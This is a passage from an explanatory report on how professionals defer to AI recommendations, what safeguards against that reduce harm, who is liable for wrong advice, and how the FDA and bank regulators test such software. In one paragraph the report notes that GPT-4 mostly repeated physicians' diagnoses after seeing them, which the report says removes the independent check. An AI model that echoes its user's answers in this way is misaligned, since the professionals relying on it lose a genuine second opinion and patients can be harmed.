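Another safeguard is to show people how far to trust the software. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 physicians trained in using language models. The physicians worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

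The rating was an average from three language models. The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences explains the colours:

- Red meant that the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

Physicians who saw these signals scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher for their diagnostic reasoning across all six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the signals helped only with the three flawed recommendations, the gain on those was about 15 points. But some of the overall gain may have come from green lights that encouraged physicians to accept correct advice. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

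The traffic light not only reminds doctors to be careful but also shows them which recommendations other models flag as doubtful. If those models can detect a mistake, a developer could use them to correct it before the doctor sees it. They would be least useful for mistakes that all three models tend to make, and they may detect errors planted by researchers more easily than ChatGPT's own.

A plain warning is an easier safeguard to add. Vicente and Matute asked students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue, with help from a biased AI. Students who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. In another experiment, a general warning about errors and bias made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes after they stopped using it.

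But warnings gave only partial protection. In a third experiment, people who had AI support and a warning still made more errors than people who worked alone. Vicente and Matute also cite research by Kim and Song in which people accepted fewer recommendations after reading about an AI's accuracy, whether the researchers described the AI as 80% right or 20% wrong. A warning that makes people doubt all advice can also lead them to reject some correct advice.

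### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make a person stop and think before deciding. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists or have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to delay an AI's suggestion, using 199 lay participants. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photograph of a meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

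| Finding the ingredient | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced to think first | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The three forcing designs did about equally well, reducing deference but not improving overall accuracy. Judging roughly from the rounded published averages, people's accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that the forcing designs reduced reliance on correct predictions. At the estimated rates, forcing people to think improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by almost four percentage points.

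People also found the forcing designs more complex. The designs seemed to help people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't, so an employer that adopted them might help its most careful staff the most.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a more elaborate version with 70 US physicians. Their prompt made GPT-4 compare its diagnosis of a written case with the physician's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise both. One group answered before seeing GPT-4's analysis, and the other saw the analysis first.

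Physicians who answered before seeing GPT-4's analysis scored 75% at first and 82% after seeing it. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, but the difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. They also spent an average of 631 seconds on each case, compared with 688 for those who answered first, but this difference could also be due to chance.

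Deciding first may still be useful, since this study gave doctors little wrong advice to resist. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as either group, and the researchers planted no errors. After the physicians who answered first saw the analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The trial also found that GPT-4 was more likely to repeat the doctor's diagnoses after seeing them. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time when it answered first, but 48% of the time when it had already seen the doctor's answers. Software that copies the doctor no longer provides an independent check, and its agreement may do harm. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an earlier pathology study in which AI advice that matched an expert's wrong estimate reinforced it, an effect the researchers called false confirmation.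 A hospital could reduce this copying by having the software save its answer before it receives the doctor's.

### Training

There is little evidence that training, a commonly proposed safeguard, prevents deference. Wrong advice still misled the trained physicians in the earlier trial in Pakistan. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching about bias did.

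Training might work better if people practised on the tool's real mistakes, since seeing an AI fail early makes people follow it less. But they may then reject it too often, as many people did in the algorithm-aversion experiments. Tian Lu's field experiment is more encouraging, because loan officers did better when urged to question the software.

### Handing uncertain cases to people

Software can also withhold a recommendation when it is likely to be wrong and leave the decision to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction. They have often tested it in simulations that assume people then decide as they would have without AI.

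In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids to patients with respiratory failure. They first treated three patients without AI, then six more with an AI that either showed all its predictions or replaced the wrong ones with a message that it "defers to you".

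| When the AI's prediction was wrong | Correct decisions | Gave treatment to patients who didn't need it | Left out treatment that patients needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians without AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Clinicians who saw the prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Clinicians told that the AI had withheld it | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions removed the extra unneeded treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. They may also have focused on the diagnoses the AI did provide. Missed treatment can be more dangerous than unneeded treatment for these patients, so withholding predictions isn't necessarily the safe choice.

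Clinicians who had used decision-support software before seemed less affected when the AI withheld a prediction. They missed needed treatment two percentage points more often than without AI, compared with 13 points for clinicians who had not used such software. But the clinicians who had used it were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

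The difficulty is probably greater in practice than the trial suggests, because the researchers knew the right diagnoses and used them to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. Software in a hospital has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it will show some wrong ones that it had rated as likely to be correct.

### Which safeguards keep the right advice

A good safeguard leads professionals to accept less wrong advice without leading them to reject more right advice. Qazi and colleagues' traffic light is the most promising one for professionals, because it points to particular recommendations instead of making doctors doubt all of them. To show that it does both, the researchers would have to compare physicians' scores separately for right and wrong advice.

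The other safeguards either fail one of the conditions or leave one untested. The forcing designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice but probably also made lay people miss some right answers. The language model's explanations led lay people to accept more advice, both right and wrong. Easily checked explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers in mazes, and the next step would be to find medical or financial decisions where software can offer something as quick to check. For example, a program that flags a loan applicant's income could display the two documents that show different amounts.

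### Can human review excuse a flawed tool?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring a person to make the final decision may reassure the public more than it protects them if people often miss software's mistakes. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make flawed tools seem acceptable and shift blame to the staff who use them. An organisation that can point to a human reviewer also has less reason to fix the tool or stop using it.

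Explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model, and students who had been warned still did worse with a biased AI than without one. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) accepts that including a person is not enough and proposes ways to keep that person actively involved, such as requiring clinicians to confirm each AI recommendation before it enters the medical record. But clinicians may start confirming recommendations without checking them. The Shanghai hospital's prescription alerts had far more effect when ignoring them took extra work. Asking people why they accept advice might encourage more checking, but it would also take time in the many cases where the advice is right.

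People sometimes know things the software doesn't. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, and they could draw on what the caller had told them. Because the decisions were real and the errors accidental, the study is stronger evidence of what reviewers can do than most laboratory studies.

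Green's criticism is strongest where reviewers have only the information the software used, as when an insurer's doctor looks at the same two codes the software compared. It is weaker where reviewers have other information, like the hotline workers or the suppliers who knew their small business customers. An organisation can measure how much its reviewers add by giving them past cases with known outcomes, including some the tool got wrong, and comparing their decisions with the tool's. If the reviewers do no better than the tool, requiring their approval won't make the decisions safer.

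## Who is liable when a recommendation is wrong

A professional can be held responsible for the software's mistakes even if their review doesn't make decisions safer. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, says that healthcare providers remain liable in most US states when something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool. Courts have ruled on few such cases, so much of the evidence on how they might treat doctors who follow or override software comes from experiments with mock jurors.

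### One injury, several defendants

Suppose a man goes to hospital with a sudden headache. A program marks his CT scan as normal, the radiologist agrees, and he goes home with a bleed in his brain that leaves him disabled.

He could sue the radiologist for negligence. In both the United States and Germany, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain, he would generally have to prove that:

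- the radiologist had a duty of care towards him;
- the radiologist breached it by giving care below the professional standard; and
- the breach caused his injury.

A wrong diagnosis doesn't prove a breach, because careful radiologists also miss some bleeds. US courts have traditionally compared a doctor with what other doctors normally do, but some now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. The difference could matter a lot when doctors defer to software. If most radiologists barely look at scans that software has cleared, one who does the same has followed custom but may not have acted reasonably.

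The man could also sue the hospital. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, although many US doctors are independent contractors. The hospital may have been negligent itself, for example by buying the program without testing it or by giving radiologists too little time to check its results.

He could bring a product liability claim against the developer. Under strict liability, he would have to prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but not that the developer was careless. One missed bleed wouldn't prove a defect, since every program misses some. He would have a better case if the program missed far more bleeds than the developer had advertised, or if the developer knew that it failed on certain scanners and hadn't warned the hospital. US courts have disagreed over whether software counts as a product.

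To win against the developer in a US civil case, the patient also has to show that a correct result would more likely than not have changed the radiologist's decision. Suppose radiologists miss 60 of 100 such bleeds when the program marks the scan as normal, but only 10 of 100 when it flags the bleed. A flag would have prevented about 50 of the 60 misses, so the program's error probably caused this one. But if radiologists ignored most flags and still missed 50 of 100 flagged bleeds, a flag would have prevented only about 10 of the 60 misses, and the claim would probably fail. Evidence that doctors defer to a program therefore helps a patient who sues its developer.

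### Few court decisions

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death lawsuit in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, which is the closest decided case it covers. The developer was not liable, because its licence left the final medical decisions to doctors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that the companies behind AI systems are responsible for what those systems do. His claim is about AI in general and doesn't settle how a court would divide the blame between a developer and a doctor who signed off on the system's advice.

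More court decisions may be slow to appear. Most malpractice cases end in private settlements, and those that go to court take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The pending lawsuits against UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna concern what the insurers owed their members, so they won't determine what a careful doctor should do with a recommendation.

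### Following and overriding advice

A doctor who gets a recommendation can follow it or override it, and it can prove right or wrong:

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor followed it | The patient gets the right care and normally has nothing to sue over | The patient may be harmed; the doctor is safer if the advice matched standard care |
| Doctor overrode it | The patient may be harmed, and the records show that the software had the right answer | The patient avoids harm, and the doctor gets no legal credit for it |

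Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that malpractice law would push doctors away from unusual advice. If software recommends five times the normal dose of a drug, a doctor who follows standard care and gives the normal dose should be fairly safe from liability, even if the higher dose would have saved the patient, but a doctor who gives the higher dose and harms the patient has no such protection. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes their conclusion that the safest use of medical AI is as a "confirmatory tool". Doctors who used it only to confirm their decisions would lose most of its value in the cases where its advice is better than their own judgment.

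But the software's records put pressure on doctors to follow its warnings. If a doctor overrides a correct warning, the patient's lawyer has written proof that the software spotted the problem. Which pressure is stronger depends partly on how jurors react.

### Mock jurors and unusual advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Each person read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg, or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. Her doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The researchers analysed responses from the 1,356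 people who passed their checks.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 with 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults. They also recruited 248 German physicians in 2023 and 2024, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries.

| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
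| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, either dose was rated 1.22 points higher when the AI recommended it, while choosing the standard dose added only 0.68. A doctor who rejected the AI's unusual advice and gave standard care was therefore rated lower (4.55) than one who followed it (5.09), the opposite of what Price, Gerke and Cohen's argument implies.

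By 2023 the AI's support raised US adults' ratings by only 0.42 points, and they rated accepting and rejecting the unusual advice about equally. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. German physicians rated the nonstandard dose 0.76 points higher when the AI had recommended it. This suggests a court-appointed expert might also treat AI advice as a partial excuse for departing from standard care.

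Both studies used the same story, and participants heard no competing expert witnesses. The AI system was one the hospital routinely used, so a doctor who typed a patient's details into a public chatbot might get less sympathy.

### Radiologists who missed what AI flagged

Researchers at Brown University and elsewhere gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed lung cancer (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). A follow-up study, published in March 2026, gave the brain-bleed case to another 282 people and varied how many times the radiologist had read the scan.

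| Brain-bleed case | Sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often AI wrongly clears scans | about 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| Follow-up: AI flagged it, and the radiologist read the scan once, after the flag | 74.7% |
| Follow-up: AI flagged it, and the radiologist read the scan before and after the flag | 52.9% |

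*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports the 72.9% figure, and AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* gives the exact follow-up figures. In the lung-cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when AI had flagged the cancer.

Jurors in these experiments judged only missed diagnoses and never saw the false alarms that a radiologist had correctly dismissed. The aneurysm software described earlier would wrongly flag about 162 of every 1,000 scans. A radiologist who correctly dismissed all 162 but also dismissed one real aneurysm could be sued over that one, with the flag as evidence. The safest legal choice is to order another test for every flag, which would mean 162 unneeded tests. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests, and everyone shares the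 cost.

A lawyer can reduce the penalty for disagreeing with AI by telling jurors how often the AI is wrong, and a hospital can reduce it by having radiologists read each scan before they see the AI's result. Jurors were much more lenient towards the radiologist who had done this, even though that radiologist missed the bleed on both readings. In some of the experiments on safeguards, recording a judgement first also made people less likely to follow wrong advice, so the legal incentive may encourage a useful habit. But radiologists may not have time for a second reading.

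### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will make developers' liability for software sold there much clearer. It replaces rules from 1985 and counts all software as a product, except free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A correction published in May 2026 settled that the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so a program that a hospital bought in 2024 stays under the old rules.

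The man with the brain bleed would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as a person is entitled to expect or as the law requires. The directive makes this easier to prove in several steps:

1. He presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as an expert's opinion that the bleed was easy to see.
2. The developer then has to disclose relevant evidence, such as the program's test results. The court can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
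3. If the developer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the program was defective. The court does the same if the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.
4. If the case is still too technically complex for him to prove, he only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.
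5. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries can remove this defence for some products.

The radiologist's negligence wouldn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. Nor would a contract, so a licence like the one in the Alabama case couldn't by itself defeat a patient's claim in the EU. The developer might argue that its instructions told doctors to check every scan, and that nobody was entitled to expect the program to be safe without that check. Courts will have to decide how much weight to give this argument when doctors are known to defer to the program.

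A hospital that develops its own product could also be treated as a manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

The new rules do little for borrowers, policyholders and investors because they cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an earlier text of the same law, explains that purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. A family that cannot buy a house because software wrongly rejected its mortgage application would have to rely on other laws.

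Patients in some countries may also have to wait, because EU directives generally give people no claim against a private company until their country has passed its own law. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

### The proposal the EU withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive to help people who sue over someone's fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts presume a causal link and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. A patient suing a radiologist or a borrower suing a bank might have benefited from such a presumption.

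Parliament's internal market committee called the AI liability proposal premature and unnecessary, and the Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). A year later, Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the AI Act mostly sets rules for how companies build and use AI, and doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation.

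### Denied coverage and US benefit law

Suppose instead that the radiologist had asked for a second scan and the man's health insurer had wrongly refused to pay for it. If he were insured through a US employer, he would probably recover very little.

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most health insurance that Americans get through private employers. In *Racist Robots and the Lack of Legal Remedies*, Dueno (2021) argues that ERISA leaves patients with few remedies when an algorithm harms them. One of its clauses overrides state laws that "relate to any employee benefit plan" (quoted by the American Action Forum). In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the US Supreme Court used ERISA to block state-law claims by two patients who said their plans' coverage decisions had injured them.

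Under ERISA itself, a patient can generally recover the benefit the plan should have paid, and sometimes legal fees, but not compensation for the injury. If the scan would have cost $2,000 and the man lost $1 million in earnings because of the missed bleed, his claim is worth about $2,000. If he never had the scan, he may have no bill to be reimbursed for. An insurer that wrongly denies care therefore risks paying little more than the care would have cost.

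Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, proposes a way for states to act despite ERISA. The Regulatory Review's *Algorithms Deny Humans Health Care* (2025) describes Oliva's earlier argument that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had the authority to regulate coverage algorithms. Monahan's *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (2026) reviews a 2026 article in which Oliva argues that patients can't wait for the federal government.

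Oliva's model law would treat a coverage algorithm as a product, much as the FDA treats a high-risk medical device. A vendor would have to validate the algorithm before selling it, monitor it afterwards and disclose enough for patients to appeal its decisions. New state offices staffed by data scientists and health researchers would enforce the law, and people could also sue. Oliva argues that because these duties fall on vendors and apply no matter who buys the software, courts could see the law as ordinary product regulation, which ERISA does not override.

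Oliva accepts that courts might disagree. Even then, the law would cover Medicare Advantage, government health plans and employer plans bought from an insurer. It would not cover the plans of employers that pay for their workers' care directly, as many large US companies do.

Software that an insurer builds for itself, such as Cigna's PxDx, may be a harder problem than software from an outside vendor, because a court could more easily conclude that the state is regulating how a health plan makes its decisions.

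Oliva answers the objection that validation would stifle innovation by arguing that a law has succeeded if it makes a clinically unsound algorithm too expensive to sell. This is convincing for unsound algorithms, but the cost of validation could also keep small vendors with sound algorithms out of the market.

### How contracts and insurance move the risk

When a court finds a hospital and a developer liable to a patient, the contract between them often determines how much each finally pays. Suppose the court orders them to pay the patient a total of $3 million, and their contract limits the developer's share to one year's licence fee of $200,000. The hospital then pays the other $2.8 million. An indemnification clause can even require the hospital to cover all of the developer's losses.

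*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) objected to vendors' indemnification clauses when it published a framework in October 2026. Individual doctors have even less bargaining power than hospitals, since they rarely negotiate the contract for the software they have to use.

Financial firms use similar terms. JPMorgan makes clients bear any losses caused by its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The EU directive doesn't change this, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

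Insurance may also not cover an AI-related injury. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses from the data company Verisk that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A malpractice policy is a separate contract, but if it had a similar exclusion, a clinic would have to pay for the injury itself. A small clinic or a start-up might not have $3 million, so the patient could win in court and still not get the full amount.

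In November 2026 the AMA called for laws that would require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. Some have already bought it. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has malpractice insurance. Anderson told Tanner that this may be a sign that technology companies expect to share liability.

### Developers, users or a common fund

The AMA wants to shield physicians who used an AI product as intended, and to make hospitals and insurers responsible when they require its use. Its principle is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. This benefits the AMA's own members, but there is a good argument for it. A developer that fixes a fault protects every patient whose scan goes through the program, not just one careful radiologist's patients. The developer also has test results that no radiologist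 can see.

Liability could also make developers too cautious. If the maker of a sepsis program is liable for the cases the program misses but not for its false alarms, the maker has a reason to set a lower threshold for alerts. Doctors would then get more false alarms and might start to ignore the alerts.

Doctors and other users can examine the patient, call the employer or ask for information that the software doesn't use. If they faced no liability, they would have less reason to check. But the threat of a lawsuit makes them more careful only if they can tell good advice from bad. When they can't, it mostly encourages them to make whichever choice is easiest to defend. Johns Hopkins researchers whom Bettelheim quotes warn that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator is in control. They found that people consistently saw physicians as more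 liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

Liability can be shared instead of falling on one party. Under the EU directive, a patient can recover the full amount from any of the companies liable for a defective product, and those companies then divide the cost among themselves. According to Anderson, Utah is also considering shared liability. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that an October 2026 AMA brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. A court could use a division like this to examine who failed to meet their own responsibilities, but the patient would still have to sue to find out.

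A no-fault fund would pay injured patients without asking who was to blame. New Zealand already compensates many medical injuries this way, and the EU directive allows countries to use such schemes when no liable company can pay. A fund would suit cases where a program made an unavoidable error and a reasonable doctor accepted it, since a negligence claim would probably fail. But careless developers and hospitals would pay no more than careful ones. The fund could charge more for tools and hospitals with more injuries, but it would then have to work out which injuries the software had caused.

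## What safety rules require before and after a system is used

Safety rules try to prevent injuries, while liability law settles who pays for them afterwards. The rules mostly do this by requiring companies to test software before people use it, monitor it afterwards, leave the final decision to a person and explain that decision to whoever it affects. Many of them rely on that person to catch the software's mistakes, but few require evidence that this happens. A US rule for cancer-diagnosis software comes closest, because it requires makers to show that doctors read scans better with the software.

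### Testing before use

By June 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices for the US market, most of them through 510(k) clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). To get this clearance, the maker has to convince the FDA that its product is "substantially equivalent" in purpose, technology and test results to one already legally on sale.

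Some types of device have extra rules. The eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* is a binding regulation for software that shows a doctor how suspicious a lesion looks. It requires the maker to present test results showing that the software "improves reader performance" among the patients it is meant for. A program that outperforms radiologists on its own would not meet this requirement if the radiologists who used it did no better than before.

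A program could still pass while its users missed most of its mistakes. In the earlier example based on Dratsch and colleagues' figures, software that was wrong in 5% of cases clearly improved readers' accuracy, from 70% to 77%, even though readers were wrong in most of those cases too. The regulation does not require the maker to report results separately for right and wrong advice.

The matching rule for software that marks suspicious spots is looser. It also requires proof that readers improve, but the tests can be "one or more standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons, or a reader study", according to the copy in AGORA's *21 CFR § 892.2070 ("Medical image analyzer")*. A standalone test can't show how a radiologist responds when the software marks the wrong spot.

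In October 2025, representatives of the radiology company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt several kinds of imaging software from 510(k) review if the manufacturer already had a clearance. They argued that the US process is burdensome and leads manufacturers to offer Americans a reduced version of their products, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

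The FDA refused the exemption in April 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency replied that, for one type of software, it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared over several years, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the manufacturers had already had a product cleared. The holds suggest that experience with one product is a poor guarantee for the next, though they don't prove that any of the products would have harmed anyone.

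The petition also claimed that radiologists readily notice changes that make a program less safe. The FDA rejected this because the right answer often isn't known until after a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, for example, a doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether the software's flag was correct.

### The exemption for decision support

A lot of clinical decision support never goes through FDA review, because a 2016 law removed some of it from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for this exemption:

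1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG trace or a genetic sequence.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

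Drug-interaction and allergy alerts can qualify. Transpara can't, because it analyses mammograms. The FDA also says that it won't enforce its device rules against some software that recommends a single option, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Small differences can decide the matter:

| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules | The FDA regulates it as a device |
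| --- | --- |
| Predicts heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts them for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Recommends a type of care for chronic back pain | Recommends one for sudden back pain after an injury |
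| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the image |

Urgency matters because a doctor in a hurry has little time to check. The guidance states that automation bias gets worse when people have to act quickly. An earlier version of the guidance also discussed both under the third condition. The FDA removed that discussion in January, which lets more software qualify, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. But the agency still considers both under the fourth condition, according to the National Law Review.

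The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language how they built and tested the software, which data it needs, and what is missing or unusual in a patient's record. Developers "may need to perform usability testing" only "in some cases". They have to give doctors a way to check the recommendation, but they generally don't have to show that doctors do check it or find mistakes by doing so.

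The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had training and reference sources, but planted errors still lowered their scores. They may not have seen the kind of background information the FDA recommends, so the trial doesn't directly test the exemption. It does show that errors can mislead doctors who have the time and means to check. If doctors can't catch the errors, the exemption removes outside testing from software that needs it.

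As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared a conversational product called UpDoc in December 2025, but describes it as a fixed protocol with a conversational interface.

In August 2026 the FDA suggested testing generative AI devices roughly as medicine tests doctors, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, says that under the proposal a product would first take standardised tests of abilities such as recognising an emergency, staying within its role and admitting uncertainty. Some products would then go through trials with actors playing patients or with real patients. The stricter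 tests would apply to products that act more independently or whose mistakes would do more harm.

The FDA discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* proposes tests of communication that cover automation bias, so the FDA might eventually ask makers of language models how their products affect deference. But the agency states that the paper doesn't propose any change in policy.

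### How banks test their own models

No US agency clears a credit model before a bank uses it. The bank tests the model, and its regulators examine how well the bank manages the risk. On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2.

The guidance defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This includes credit scorecards and value-at-risk models, but not a fixed rule such as "refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income", unless the rule is based on such a theory.

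Before a bank first uses a model, it should normally examine the design and compare the model's estimates with real outcomes. If a scorecard gives each of 1,000 past borrowers a 7% risk of default, about 70 should have defaulted. If 110 did, the difference is much too large to be due to chance, and the bank should adjust the scorecard or rebuild it.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to report them and have enough influence to get them fixed. For example, a junior analyst who finds an error but can't delay the launch lacks the necessary influence.

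SR 11-7 already called for effective challenge when JPMorgan approved its faulty value-at-risk model under time pressure in January 2012. SR 26-2 still allows a bank to use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent. The bank should then watch the model's limitations more closely and perhaps restrict its use, but people are most tempted to skip such precautions when the need is urgent.

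In this kind of review, experts look for faults in the model. Finding individual applicants whom the model has misjudged is a separate task, done by loan officers. The guidance doesn't call for a test of whether they can do it, so a bank could follow all of the guidance and still not know whether its officers improve on the scorecard.

The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with complex models may also need it. It isn't binding, and a bank that ignores it won't face "supervisory criticism" for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

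SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should apply their general risk controls to these systems. Banks therefore have detailed guidance on how to test a regression that scores applicants, but very little on how to test a language model that reads applicants' bank statements.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdraws 1997 guidance on credit scoring. It announces a planned request for information on banks' use of AI, which could lead to new guidance.

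This lighter approach is defensible because a small bank with a few simple models shouldn't need the same paperwork as JPMorgan, and detailed rules for AI agents could be out of date within months. But small banks may have fewer people who can question a model bought from a supplier, and mistakes in a widely sold model can affect many banks at once.

### Monitoring after release

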